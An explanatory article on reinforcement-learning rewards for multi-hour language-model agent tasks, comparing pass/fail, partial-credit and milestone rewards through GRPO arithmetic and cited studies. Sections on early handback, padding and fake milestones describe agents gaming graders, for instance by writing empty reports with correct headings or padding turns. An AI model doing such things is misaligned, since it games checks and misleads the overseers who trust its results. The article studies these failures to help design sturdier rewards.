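# Binary outcome rewards versus partial-credit and milestone rewards for multi-hour agent tasks

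## What are binary, partial-credit and milestone rewards, and how does an agent learn from them?

A language-model agent is a language model that works through tools. Given a task, it runs a command or calls a program, reads the result and chooses its next step, repeating this until it submits its work or uses up its budget. Developers now give agents jobs that can last for hours, such as repairing a data pipeline or reproducing the results of a research paper. Reinforcement learning is one way to make agents better at these jobs. The model attempts a task and receives a numerical score, called the reward, and the training algorithm then adjusts the model to make the choices in better-scoring attempts more likely.

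Training designers can reward an agent only for finishing a task, or also for making progress on it. If progress counts, an agent that does three quarters of the task scores higher than one that does none. This choice affects how quickly the agent learns. It may also affect whether the agent learns to keep working on a hard task or to hand it back half-finished, though there is still little direct evidence on this.

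### How an agent learns from a score

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, describe the process in terms of states, actions and rewards. The state is everything currently in the model's input, the action is what the model produces next, and an episode is the whole sequence until the model stops. For a model that only writes text, each new state is the old text plus one more token (a word or word fragment). An agent's state also includes the output of its tools, which the model did not write and often could not have predicted. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a survey of more than five hundred works, treats an ordinary answer as a single decision and an agent's run as a long series of decisions made with only a partial view of its environment.

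A rollout is one attempt by the agent, from the first action to the end of the run. The verifier is the program or judge that checks the work and produces the reward.

Training shapes the agent's decision to stop in the same way as its other decisions, because stopping is also an action. In *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (2026), for example, the agent at each turn either calls a tool or takes a "finish" action, which ends the episode and returns the answer.

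A raw score does not tell the algorithm whether a rollout was good, because 0.4 may be excellent on a hard task and poor on an easy one. Older methods solve this by training a second model, often about as large as the first, to estimate what score to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which has the model attempt the same task several times and takes the average reward of that group as the yardstick. The result is the group-relative advantage:

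advantage = (reward of this rollout − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose an agent attempts a task four times, and the verifier passes one rollout and fails the others. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The successful rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.43, or about +1.73. Each failed rollout gets (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.43, or about −0.58. The update then pushes the model to assign "higher probability to higher-advantage completions", as *SVoT* (2026) describes the same formula. To keep the change small, the algorithm limits the gain from shifting a token's probability in one update, and a penalty keeps the model close to a reference copy of itself.

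The advantages depend only on differences between rewards within the group. Adding 0.3 to all four rewards would not change the advantages, and four equal rewards would give every rollout an advantage of zero, which becomes a serious problem on long tasks. In the basic version of the formula in *DeepSeekMath*, every token of a rollout also receives the same advantage. Training therefore makes a pointless detour in the successful rollout more likely along with the useful work, and makes an hour of sound work in a failed rollout less likely along with the mistake that caused the failure.

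### One unfinished job under three rewards

*TEV* (Hu, Pramanick and colleagues, 2026) introduces Tev-Gym, a collection of 1,170 training tasks. In one task, for example, the agent receives six months of messy retail data and must turn it into a data warehouse (a clean, organized database) and two summary files. The task generator is designed to add faults to the data, such as duplicate rows, missing records and category names that change over time.

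A simplified version of the job has four stages: load the records, normalise them into consistent tables, aggregate them into totals, and write the report. As an illustration, suppose the verifier runs 20 hidden tests: five for loading, five for normalising, six for aggregating and four for the report. In attempt A, the agent loads and normalises everything correctly, gets half of the totals right and stops without writing a report, so it passes 13 tests.

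A binary outcome reward, also called a pass/fail reward, is 1 if the final work passes every check and 0 otherwise. Attempt A earns 0. *Agentic Policy Optimization via Instruction-Policy Co-Evolution* (2025) gives the usual form for tasks with a known answer, in which a fixed rule returns 1 only if the agent's final action matches that answer.

A partial-credit reward is a score between 0 and 1 for how much of the task the final work satisfies. If the score is the fraction of tests passed, attempt A earns 0.65 for passing 13 of 20 tests.

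A milestone reward gives credit for reaching named intermediate stages. If each of the four stages is worth 0.25, and a stage counts only once all its tests pass, attempt A earns 0.50. Partial-credit and milestone rewards are both called graded rewards because they can give credit even when the agent doesn't fully succeed.

The two graded rewards can rank two failed attempts differently. In attempt B, for example, the agent lets some duplicate rows through at the start and carries the error into every later stage, but still produces a report. It passes four of the five loading tests, four of the five normalising tests, three of the six totals tests and three of the four report tests.

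| Reward | Attempt A: two stages right, third half right, no report | Attempt B: all four stages attempted, errors in each | Finished task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary outcome | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Partial-credit (tests passed) | 0.65 | 0.70 | 1 |
| Milestone (stages completed) | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |

A colleague taking over the work would probably prefer A, whose tables are correct as far as they go, to B, which has a fundamental fault. But B passes a larger fraction of the tests, so a reward based on that fraction would favour B. Any graded reward contains a judgement like this about what counts as progress, and the agent will learn from it whether or not it is a good one.

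With a pass/fail reward, an agent can finish the work and still score 0. In Tev-Gym, a rollout passes only if the agent takes the submit action and the verifier accepts what it submitted. Hu and colleagues show a group of eight rollouts on one warehouse task by a 27-billion-parameter model they had already trained. All eight scored 0 on the pass/fail reward. Five ran out of context (the amount of text the model can hold in a run), two submitted an incomplete warehouse, and one built a complete warehouse but never submitted it.

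### Three design choices behind the word "dense"

Researchers often call graded rewards "dense" and pass/fail rewards "sparse". These terms don't distinguish between three decisions that a designer can make separately: what the verifier grades, when the agent receives credit, and how the item scores combine into one number.

Yang and colleagues sort the sources of reward into models trained on human or machine preferences, fixed rules and tests, and language models that act as judges. Tests suit code, but grading stages takes more preparation because the designer must know what a correct intermediate state looks like. Hu and colleagues solve this by generating the correct warehouse first and damaging a copy of it for the agent, so the grader can compare each stage of the repair with the original. A judge can cover behaviour that no test captures, but the reward then depends on the judge's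 opinion. *CM2* (2026), a training method for agents that use tools in conversation, leaves less room for opinion by splitting the intended behaviour of each turn into yes/no criteria, each tied to explicit evidence. The choice of source doesn't determine whether the reward is binary or graded, since a judge can return just a pass or fail and a test suite can return a fraction.

Rewards also differ in when the agent receives them. *DeepSeekMath* describes outcome supervision, which gives the model one reward at the end of its output, and process supervision, in which a second model scores every reasoning step. Under process supervision, each token receives the sum of the normalised step rewards from that point onwards, so a step gets credit for what it led to but not for what came before it. Fine-grained grading does not require rewards along the way. *CM2* pairs detailed criteria with "sparse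 reward assignment". *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a set of 46 long tasks for testing agents, likewise splits each task into subtasks but computes the score once, from the machine's state when the agent finishes.

Hu and colleagues reward the agent during the run. After every turn, a scorer rates the current state of the work from 0 to 1. This rating is called the progress potential, and the agent's reward is its change since the previous turn. Completing a stage earns a positive reward, and overwriting a correct table with a corrupted one earns a negative reward. If the potential goes from 0 to 0.25 to 0.50 to 0.625, the rewards are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.125. They add up to the final value of 0.625 because the intermediate values cancel. The total for the rollout is therefore always the same as with a single reward at the end, and only the credit given to each turn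 changes. This isn't true of a scheme that rewards each milestone when the agent first reaches it and never takes the reward back. Under that scheme, an agent could load the data, collect the reward and then delete the table.

The simplest way to combine the items is a weighted average, which Li and colleagues use with equal weights by default. Designers can also add a gate, a condition that must hold before the agent receives any graded credit. In one Tev-Gym task, the agent writes a report on savings in a company's cloud bill. The grader first checks that both output files open and aren't empty, and that the claimed savings lie between zero and the current total cost. It awards points for coverage, correct actions, accuracy and completeness only if these checks pass.

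The warehouse task uses a related rule within its score. The potential is a weighted sum over nodes, which are checkable states such as "facts" (the transaction table) or "aggregates". The grader caps each node's credit at the lowest score among that node and all the nodes it depends on, so a correct total built on a wholly wrong transaction table earns nothing. If each stage depends on the one before, attempt B's report counts for 0.50 even though it passes 75% of its tests, because the totals it depends on pass only 50% of theirs. The four stages then score 0.80, 0.80, 0.50 and 0.50, an average of 0.65. Attempt A, which now gets half credit for its half-right totals, averages 0.625.

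The last part of the reward is a bonus for a full pass. Hu and colleagues give a rollout 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails, plus a quarter of its final potential. A finished and submitted task earns 1.25, while attempts A and B each earn about 0.16. A failed rollout can earn at most 0.25, so every complete rollout ranks above every incomplete one. Whether an agent that is unsure of finishing does better to carry on or to stop also depends on its chance of finishing.

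### Early handback, padding and fake milestones

Early handback means that the agent ends the run and returns unfinished work although it could have continued. Li and colleagues observed it when they tested 17 models. On one task, seven models stopped with scores between 0.80 and 0.87 and roughly 20 minutes left. Across the benchmark, the agent ended the run itself in 19% of the unresolved runs. In another 79%, the time limit, normally 90 minutes, cut off an agent that was still working, which is not early handback. The study tested models that were already trained, so it had no pass/fail control, and its results show that early handback happens but not which reward produced it.

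A verifier that inspects only the output files gives the same zero to an agent that stops for a good reason and to one that gives up after ten minutes. Suppose the March sales records are missing from the warehouse input and no other file contains them. The agent should say so and stop. If the instructions allow two readings of "monthly revenue" and a wrong guess would spoil the totals, it should ask the user. Current training tasks seldom include such cases, because their makers screen for solvable tasks. In Tev-Gym, the damaged input always determines the correct answer, two independently written solvers must agree on it, and the agent has a command line but no user to ask. Tasks like these are good for measuring persistence, but they give an agent no practice in recognising when it should stop.

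Padding is extra steps or output that raise the reward without advancing the task. If the designer rewards the current level of progress at every turn, instead of the increase, an agent with the warehouse half built can list its tables ten more times and collect ten more rewards of 0.50. Hu and colleagues tried a reward of this type on a 9-billion-parameter model, alongside their own reward and a pass/fail control. The rollouts grew longer, and more of them ran out of context before the agent submitted anything. Padding would produce this pattern, but longer rollouts alone do not prove that the added turns were idle.

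A fake milestone is evidence that a stage is complete, produced without doing the work. If the check for the report stage covers only the file's name and column headings, an agent can write the headings, leave the rows empty and still get the credit. Hu and colleagues test their graders against 14 tricks, including empty output, minimal output in the correct format and a copy of the input, and reject any task whose grader scores one of these above zero. The designers came up with the tricks themselves, so they are examples of what a grader has to withstand and not evidence of what trained agents did.

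### How long the training tasks are

Few of the tasks in published training results last multiple hours. Hu and colleagues timed Gemini 3.6 Flash, a Google model, on samples from Tev-Gym and five earlier collections of training tasks. The median rollout, timed from the first action to the last step, took 12.4 minutes in Tev-Gym and between 0.5 and 2.0 minutes in the earlier collections. These figures measure how long one fairly strong agent ran, not how long a person would need, but they allow a fair comparison between collections.

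Agents are tested on longer tasks than they are trained on. Runs on Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench average 88.9 minutes, and Hu and colleagues also evaluated their trained models on tasks that they estimate would each take an expert eight hours. But they capped training rollouts at 64 tool calls and about 65,000 tokens. Even this cap was tight for the untrained 27-billion-parameter model, which ran out of context before submitting in 52% of its rollouts. Gemini, which did not have such a low cap, made more than 60 tool calls in 28% of its rollouts.

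## Why does a pass/fail reward teach less as tasks get longer?

An agent learns from a group of rollouts only if their rewards differ. With a pass/fail reward, this means the group must contain at least one pass and one failure. Each stage added to a task is another chance to fail, so on long tasks passes become rare and most groups contain only failures.

### How often a group teaches nothing

Suppose a task has six stages, the agent has a 0.6 probability of getting each one right, and an error in any stage makes the final work fail. If the stages are independent, the chance of a pass is 0.6^6, or 4.7%. The chance that eight rollouts all fail is then (1 − 0.047)^8, or about 68%, so training gains nothing from roughly two out of three groups of eight rollouts.

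A silent group is a group of rollouts that all receive the same reward. If each rollout passes with probability p and the group has G rollouts, they all pass with probability p^G and all fail with probability (1 − p)^G:

probability of a silent group = p^G + (1 − p)^G

The first term matters on tasks the agent has nearly mastered, but when the pass rate is low, the second term makes up almost the whole sum.

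| Chance that one rollout passes | Silent groups of 8 | Silent groups of 16 | Silent groups of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 43% | 19% | 3% |
| 0.05 | 66% | 44% | 19% |
| 0.01 | 92% | 85% | 72% |

If each stage succeeds with probability 0.6, all eight rollouts in a group fail 14% of the time on a three-stage task, 68% on a six-stage task and 98% on a twelve-stage task. When they all fail, they get the same reward, so the model can't learn from comparing them. Length here is the number of stages that can go wrong, which is only loosely related to hours. An agent that gets each stage right 99% of the time still passes a 30-stage task in 74% of its rollouts, compared with 4% for an agent that gets each stage right 90% of the time. Noticing and repairing mistakes raises the success rate per stage, so a task that teaches one model nothing can still be useful for training another.

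In real collections of tasks, a pass/fail reward gives a signal on fewer tasks than the formula suggests, because some tasks are much harder than others. Hu and colleagues ran Gemini 3.6 Flash eight times on each of 92 Tev-Gym tasks, and it passed in 29% of its rollouts. If it had the same 29% chance of passing every task, it would have passed about 94% of them at least once in eight attempts. It passed only 40% at least once, so a pass/fail reward would have given no signal on the other 60%.

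### A near-miss scores the same as an idle run

Pass/fail rewards also lose information when a group contains both passes and failures. In a group of eight with one pass, the pass gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each failure gets about −0.38. Suppose the failures include attempt A from the warehouse example, which passed 13 of 20 tests, and a rollout in which the agent listed the input files and quit. Both get the same advantage, so the update discourages A's correct loading and normalising as strongly as it discourages quitting. An agent that worked for two more hours and narrowly failed would get no credit for the extra work.

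These errors tend to cancel over many groups. Agents that load the data correctly pass more often than agents that don't, so correct loading eventually gets a positive advantage on average. But this averaging requires many successful rollouts, and long tasks produce few. Until enough accumulate, each update depends heavily on whichever rollout happened to succeed.

### What 192 failed rollouts still had to teach

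To measure how much a pass/fail reward can miss, Hu and colleagues ran an untrained and a trained 27-billion-parameter model eight times each on 12 warehouse tasks, producing 192 rollouts in 24 groups. Every rollout earned 0 on the pass/fail reward, so it provided no learning signal in any group. The progress potential varied within every group.

Some of the zeros came from running out of context rather than from an inability to do the work. Most of the rollouts in the group described earlier ran out, and a larger budget might have turned some of them into passes. The tasks were also all of one kind, and Tev-Gym tasks typically take minutes, so the measurement is weak evidence about jobs that take hours.

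The problem extends beyond warehouses. In a wider probe of Tev-Gym, Hu and colleagues ran the untrained model once on each task, and it passed 3.2% of them. If that is its average pass rate, at least 77% of groups of eight attempts would contain no pass, as would at least 46% of the groups of 24 used in training. Differences in difficulty between tasks can only raise these shares.

The algorithm can learn from differences in the progress score, but how well it learns depends on how accurate the score is. The standard formula divides by the spread of rewards in the group, so it magnifies small differences. If half the rollouts end with a potential of 0.60 and half with 0.62, their advantages are −1 and +1, the same as if half had made no progress and half had finished. A small grading error can therefore have a large effect in a group with no passes.

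### Why the signal sinks into the noise

Counting silent groups treats every mixed group as useful, however noisy it is. Training uses sampled rollouts to estimate the direction in which to change the model. The average of this estimate is the signal, and its spread across rollouts is the noise. In *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026) prove that with an outcome-only reward, the signal-to-noise ratio shrinks in proportion to p^(n/2), where n is the number of intermediate results the agent must reach and p is the chance of reaching each one once its prerequisites are in place.

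In the proof, the reward is non-zero only if the agent reaches all n results, which happens with probability p^n. The average update therefore shrinks roughly as p^n, while the spread of the updates shrinks only as the square root of that, p^(n/2). The ratio of the average to the spread thus shrinks roughly as p^(n/2).

Averaging over more rollouts improves the ratio only in proportion to the square root of their number. To keep the ratio constant as stages are added, the number of rollouts must grow as 1/p^n. With p at 0.6, each extra stage requires 1.67 times as many rollouts, and going from six stages to twelve requires about 21 times as many.

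Under the same model, graded rewards avoid this exponential fall. If the agent receives a single score for the whole rollout, equal to the fraction of results reached, the ratio falls as 1/√n, given some conditions on how the results depend on each other. If each turn gets credit only for the results it adds, the ratio depends more on the structure of the task. It grows as √n when the results are independent and stays roughly constant when each depends on the one before. In the worst case, where many results become reachable together after a long chain of prerequisites, the ratio again falls as 1/√n.

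The theorem rests on strong assumptions:

- Every result has the same chance of success, and this chance stays the same as the task grows.
- Successes are independent of each other, apart from the prerequisites.
- The agent attempts one result per turn and never returns to repair an earlier one.
- Each turn's contribution to the update is independent of the others and has the same statistical properties.

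The proof also uses the raw reward, without subtracting the group average as GRPO does. Subtracting it should not solve the outcome-only reward's problem, because the average is already close to zero on a long task. The ability to go back and correct mistakes matters more, because an agent that tests and corrects its tables can avoid much of the compounding failure that the theorem assumes.

Fu and colleagues simulated a path-finding task in which an agent needed more than 12 million samples to reach the goal once. A task with a success rate of 0.6 per stage would need about 32 stages to be that hard. They also trained language models on two sets of synthetic tasks, comparing turn-by-turn credit with a pass/fail control on each. One set consisted of independent arithmetic puzzles, and the other of matrix operations that the model had to perform in order. The advantage of turn-by-turn credit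 grew with the number of steps, and it grew faster on the independent puzzles, as the theorem predicts.

A third experiment used mathematical word problems in which the shortest route to the answer had 8, 16 or 24 steps. Outcome-only training raised the success rate from 13% to 68% on the shortest problems, but only from 5.6% to 8.4% on the middle ones and from 5.6% to 9.1% on the longest. A graded reward for each segment of the solution did slightly worse on the shortest problems, at 65%, but reached 19% on the longest. With outcome-only training, the 16-step and 24-step problems started from the same success rate and had similarly small gains. This fits the idea that outcome-only training depends on how often the model already succeeds, and that length matters only because it affects that rate. The model had about 4,000 tokens per problem, so the experiment tests chains of dependent steps,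 not hours of work with tools.

### The case for outcome-only training

*Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) accepts the calculation about silent groups but not the conclusion that long tasks need graded rewards. It argues that outcome-only training appears to hit a ceiling because researchers commonly run too few rollouts per task and then let the model's behaviour become too narrow. The evidence comes mainly from AppWorld, a simulated set of nine everyday apps. The agent writes and runs Python code to carry out a user's request, and hidden tests check the apps' final state.

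The researchers trained Qwen3-14B, an open 14-billion-parameter model, on 90 AppWorld tasks with a pass/fail reward. An average rollout had 42.5 turns and about 11,000 tokens. A training step, which included up to 2,880 rollouts and the model update, took 28 minutes on average, so a typical rollout took less time than that.

They call the shortage of mixed groups "signal starvation". Earlier AppWorld studies used groups of at most eight, and some dropped the hardest tasks after finding that they harmed training. On a task with a 5% pass rate, only 34% of groups of eight are mixed, and most of these contain a single pass. A lone pass in a group of G rollouts has an advantage of √(G − 1), which is G − 1 times the magnitude of each failure's advantage. The hard tasks therefore usually contributed nothing to training, then produced a large, noisy update when one rollout passed.

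The remedy is to choose the group size from data. A trial run estimates the pass rate p on the hardest tasks, and the designer picks the share of mixed groups to aim for:

group size ≈ ln(1 − target share) ÷ ln(1 − p)

At a 5% pass rate, about 32 rollouts are needed for an 80% chance of at least one pass, and the main run used that number. The researchers also kept the hardest tasks in training. They limited the total length of a rollout but not the length of each turn's output, so that long rollouts in which the agent recovers from a mistake could finish.

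The other failure is "policy drift". With only 90 training tasks, the model sees the same ones repeatedly and can settle into a few habits and stop trying alternatives. Its rollouts then become alike, so more groups provide no training signal. To prevent this, the researchers added a small penalty for moving away from the original model. They used each batch of rollouts for just one update, so the model never learned from the behaviour of an older version of itself. They also weighted every token equally, because the usual method of averaging within each rollout gives tokens in long rollouts less weight. They kept the reward pass/fail because they argued that partial credit can lead a model to do work that scores well but doesn't lead to a finished task.

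The average pass rate on 168 standard test tasks rose from 22.8% to 79.5%. Raising the turn limit from 50 to 100 at test time, along with a larger context and different sampling settings, increased it to 83.2%. The run submitted to the public leaderboard scored 86.9%, the top result in February 2026. It scored 67.6% on a harder set that included unfamiliar apps. After about ten training steps, there were no more groups in which every rollout failed.

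The researchers then retrained the model several times, changing one part of the method each time. Using groups of eight lowered performance by 16.4 percentage points, removing the penalty lowered it by 7.0, and dropping the hardest tasks lowered it by 6.0. Replacing the pass/fail reward with the fraction of tests passed lowered it by 1.8 points. They trained each version only once and call this last difference suggestive, but it is a direct comparison of the two rewards, and partial credit brought no visible benefit.

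But this comparison used groups of 32, where the pass/fail reward already provided plenty of signal. Partial credit can help most when groups are small or passes are very rare, and the study did not test it with groups of eight. The version with groups of eight also trained on a quarter as many rollouts, so less training may explain some of its 16.4-point loss. The researchers say the most important missing check is a comparison with equal computing power.

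The initial pass rate also explains much of the apparent conflict with Tev-Gym. The untrained AppWorld model already passed 22.8% of the standard test tasks. If all tasks were equally hard at that rate, almost every group of 32 rollouts would contain at least one pass. At the 3.2% that Hu and colleagues measured, at least 35% of groups of 32 would contain none. Outcome-only training can work well if the agent already succeeds occasionally and it is practical to repeat rollouts dozens of times. The AppWorld run used 259,200 rollouts and took 42 hours on 64 GPUs. If each rollout lasted two hours, that many would take more than 500,000 hours of agent time.

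*Explore More, Drift Less* also reports that a 9-billion-parameter model improved from 31.3% to 47.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair problems from real code repositories. Rollouts had up to 80 turns and a time limit of 90 minutes. The reward was nearly binary. A wrong patch earned 0, but a rollout that crashed, timed out or produced no usable patch earned −0.2, so a group with no passes could still teach the agent to produce a patch. The experiment had no partial-credit run for comparison, so it shows only that a nearly binary reward can work on such tasks.

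The AppWorld work also showed that pass/fail rewards give 0 for both server faults and bad work. Longer rollouts leave more time for such faults. Training runs stalled at a pass rate of about 47% before the researchers stabilised their servers, and comparable runs reached 73% to 74% afterwards. The final system also excluded rollouts that the server had broken, but the researchers could not separate the effect of removing zeros caused by server faults from the effect of losing fewer rollouts.

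### Where the binary remedies run out

Designers can keep the pass/fail reward and change which rollouts the algorithm collects, but a remedy has to raise the probability that a rollout passes, p, to help much. Getting one pass takes 1/p rollouts on average, however the designer groups them.

Larger groups are more likely to be mixed, meaning that they contain both passes and failures, but the size needed grows quickly as the pass rate falls. For an 80% chance of a mixed group, the agent needs 16 rollouts at a 10% pass rate, 32 at 5% and 161 at 1%. If each rollout takes 90 minutes, 161 of them add up to about 240 hours of agent time for one task in one update. Larger groups also contain more passes, which makes the update less erratic. At a 5% pass rate, 83% of mixed groups of eight have only one pass, compared with 40% of mixed groups of 32. But a near-miss still gets the same advantage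 as a run in the same group that did nothing, and if the agent never passes a task, no group will be mixed, however large.

Another common remedy is to discard groups in which every rollout passes or every rollout fails, since they provide no learning signal, and sample new groups until the batch is full. However, the discarded rollouts still take time to run. At a 1% pass rate, it takes about 13 groups of eight, or 104 rollouts, to find one group with both passes and failures. The remaining groups also come mostly from easier tasks, so the training set loses the tasks that the agent most needs to learn.

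Fu and colleagues found a severe case of this on mathematics problems that the untrained model had failed in all 16 attempts. Outcome-only training could use around 0.2% of the rollouts, while their graded reward could use around 95%. In Tev-Gym, a training step for a 9-billion-parameter model took 16.7 GPU-hours with a pass/fail reward and 9.0 with a graded one. A likely reason is that pass/fail training had to replace more discarded groups.

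Starting with easier tasks can raise p, the success rate per stage. If practice lifts p from 0.6 to 0.8, the chance of passing a six-stage task rises from 4.7% to 26%. Hu and colleagues trained their 9-billion-parameter model only on the smallest versions of their tasks, but the model trained with a pass/fail reward did no better than the untrained one on a separate test of long tasks. The smallest versions contain less data, but where a task comes in several sizes, every size has the same workflow. They therefore reduce the work in each stage but not the number of stages, and the chance of passing falls exponentially as the number of stages grows.

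The agent also stops learning from easy tasks once it has mastered them, because every rollout passes. On AppWorld, the easier tasks stopped providing a learning signal well before the hardest ones. Short tasks also leave out some of what makes long ones hard, such as tracing a wrong total back to a decision made two hours earlier. A designer therefore needs a steady supply of tasks of intermediate difficulty and has to keep moving the agent to longer ones.

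A related approach starts the agent partway through a hard task. Privileged On-Policy Exploration gives the model the opening of a correct solution in half of the prompts and asks it to continue. Fewer steps remain, so passes become more likely, and the reward can stay binary. It was the best of the methods that Fu and colleagues compared with their own on the hardest mathematics problems. It beat ordinary outcome-only training, although the graded reward did better overall. For the warehouse task, the designer could give the agent correctly loaded and normalised tables and ask for the totals and the report. But this requires a correct intermediate state for each starting point, which is also most of what the designer would need to build a milestone reward.

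## When does each reward make it pay to stop early?

Graded rewards give a learning signal on tasks the agent never finishes because they give credit for unfinished work. An agent that has completed three of five stages can therefore submit them and keep the credit, or continue and risk losing it by breaking them. A pass/fail reward gives no credit for unfinished work, so the agent risks no reward by continuing.

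Carrying on pays if

expected reward after continuing − cost of continuing > reward for the work as it stands

Anything that makes a longer run score lower, such as a length penalty, counts against continuing. The agent doesn't need to calculate whether to stop or continue, because over many rollouts, training moves it towards whichever earns more reward, as long as it sometimes tries both.

### Two cases in which the rewards disagree

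The numbers in these two cases are illustrative. In case A, the agent has completed three of five equal stages. If it continues, it finishes the task with probability 0.3, changes nothing with probability 0.5 and breaks two stages with probability 0.2. Continuing carries a penalty of 0.05.

Under a graded reward equal to the fraction of stages completed, stopping earns 0.60. Continuing earns an average of 0.3 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.64, or 0.59 after the 0.05 penalty for continuing, so stopping is slightly better. Under a pass/fail reward, stopping earns 0 and continuing earns an average of 0.3 − 0.05 = 0.25, so continuing is much better.

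In case B, the agent has made the same progress but is unlikely to finish. Continuing finishes the task with probability 0.02, adds one stage with probability 0.48 and changes nothing with probability 0.50, with the same 0.05 deduction. Under the graded reward, continuing is now the better choice, with an expected value of 0.704 − 0.05 = 0.654. Under the pass/fail reward, stopping is better because continuing has an expected value of 0.02 − 0.05 = −0.03.

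The table adds the mixed reward that Hu and colleagues used, which pays 1 for a pass plus 0.25 times the final progress.

| Reward | Case A: stop | Case A: continue | Case B: stop | Case B: continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.03 |
| Fraction of stages | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.654 |
| 1 for a pass + 0.25 × progress | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.15 | 0.146 |

The pattern is easier to see after subtracting the value of stopping from the value of continuing. Let q be the probability that continuing finishes the task, and d the average change in progress. Continuing is then better by:

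- q − cost under the pass/fail reward
- d − cost under the fraction of stages
- q + 0.25d − cost under the mixed reward

In case A, q is 0.3 and d is 0.04, because the chance of breaking two stages nearly cancels the chance of finishing. In case B, q is 0.02 and d is 0.104. Under the pass/fail reward, progress earns nothing unless the task is finished. Under the fraction-of-stages reward, completing the last stage earns no more than completing any other. The mixed reward counts both finishing and partial progress, but in case B they add up to 0.046, just less than the cost.

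Without the cost, all three rewards would favour continuing in both cases. A pass/fail reward with no cost never favours abandoning unfinished work, because continuing can't score below zero, but it doesn't favour continuing either if the agent has no chance of finishing. A graded reward with no cost favours stopping only if the agent expects further work to lower its score.

An agent can also reduce the harm by saving a copy of its work before continuing and restoring the copy if it breaks something. In case A, this raises the average graded reward for continuing to 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72, or 0.67 after the 0.05 deduction for continuing, which makes continuing clearly better than stopping. This only works if the agent notices the damage, so the incentive to stop early partly depends on how well it checks its own work.

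The calculation leaves out the agent's ability to reconsider after every step, which makes continuing more valuable than a single all-or-nothing gamble. It also leaves out the possibility that the agent has already finished without being sure of it. Near the end of a task, the agent therefore has something to lose by continuing, even under a pass/fail reward. If its work has a 70% chance of passing, stopping has an expected reward of 0.70. An extra round of checks that raises the chance to 80% is worth a 0.05 penalty, but a risky rewrite that lowers it to 60% isn't worth doing.

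### Where the cost of continuing comes from

Many training methods have no explicit penalty for long runs. They score only the final work and don't discount later rewards. Yang and colleagues report that nearly all frameworks for training language models set the discount factor to 1, so a reward counts in full however late it arrives.

Designers penalize length when they want shorter outputs. Among the methods Yang and colleagues describe, ThinkPrune gives zero reward to any response over a token limit and lowers the limit over successive rounds of training. DAPO subtracts a penalty that grows the further a response runs past a length threshold.

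A length penalty applied to every rollout can teach an agent to give up on hard tasks. Suppose four rollouts all fail under a pass/fail reward, and length penalties leave them with rewards of −0.01, −0.04, −0.05 and −0.06. Without the penalties, the rewards would be equal and the group would provide no training signal. With them, the shortest rollout, in which the agent gave up first, gets an advantage of about +1.6 after normalization, so a difference of a few hundredths strongly reinforces quitting.

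A designer can limit this effect by choosing which rollouts are penalised and how low a reward can fall. *Long-MDR* (2026), a method for training research agents that handle both text and images, doesn't let rewards fall below zero, so failed rollouts that earned no credit all score zero whatever their penalties. Its idle, cap and loop penalties apply only to unsuccessful rollouts, so a successful agent can finish early or continue its research without incurring them. The method still penalises repeated searches when the final answer is correct.

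Discounting multiplies the reward instead of subtracting from it. With a discount factor of 0.95 per turn, a reward that arrives 20 turns later keeps about 36% of its value. Suppose that continuing in case A takes 20 turns, that the agent receives its whole reward at the end, and that this discount replaces the fixed cost. Under the fraction-of-stages reward, continuing is now worth about 0.23, compared with 0.60 for stopping at once. Under the pass/fail reward, it is worth about 0.11, compared with 0. Discounting can make stopping early much more attractive under a graded reward, but it can't make abandoning unfinished work better under a pass/fail reward, where it favours quick successes over slow ones.

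In *ProCredit*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested discounting on AppWorld's simulated apps, using a reward for each increase in progress. A discount factor of 0.95 shortened the rollouts, but the agent solved fewer hard tasks. Training without a discount worked better at all three model sizes, from 4 to 35 billion parameters. Another method, GiGPO, used the same progress rewards with its default discount of 0.95. At the largest size, it completed 57% of the standard test tasks, compared with 75% for a pass/fail control, and Ma and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the discount. These tasks take dozens of turns, not hours, and a per-turn discount would reduce distant rewards even more on longer tasks.

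### How a group can reward the best quitter

The stopping calculation compares stopping with continuing for the same agent at the same point. Group-relative training compares complete rollouts, so it can favour an agent that stopped while its score was still high.

Suppose four rollouts get graded scores of 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2, and none of them passes. The average is 0.35 and the standard deviation is about 0.17, so the first rollout gets an advantage of about +1.5. If that rollout ended because the agent quit after three stages, the update makes quitting more likely, along with the good work that came before it. Under a pass/fail reward, all four rollouts score 0, so the group doesn't push the agent toward either persisting or quitting.

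The mixed reward doesn't change this result. In a group without a pass, it multiplies every score and the spread of the scores by 0.25, so the advantages stay the same. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the weight cancels in such a group, which makes progress the entire objective. The bonus for a full pass matters only if at least one rollout earns it. The table shows what happens to the rollout that quit early if a finished rollout replaces one of those that scored 0.2.

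| Reward | Quitter's advantage, no pass in the group | Quitter's advantage, one pass in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail | 0 | −0.58 |
| Fraction of stages | +1.51 | +0.17 |
| 1 for a pass + 0.25 × progress | +1.51 | −0.48 |

When one attempt in the group passes, the mixed reward discourages stopping early almost as strongly as the pass/fail reward does. On long tasks, however, most groups contain no passing attempt, so the bonus for passing is usually missing where the incentive to stop early is strongest.

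The advantage of +1.5 comes from comparing the rollout that quit with three weaker attempts, so it doesn't show whether quitting was better than continuing. In other groups, some rollouts will reach 0.6 and continue. If they end above 0.6 on average, training will eventually favour continuing. But this correction requires examples of both choices, and an agent that almost always stops at 0.6 will produce few examples of continuing.

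Turn-by-turn credit can separate the decision to stop from the work before it. Hu and colleagues use a training method that credits each turn with the rewards still to come, minus the group's average for the same turn. Submitting incomplete work adds no progress and no pass bonus, so the submission earns a reward of 0.

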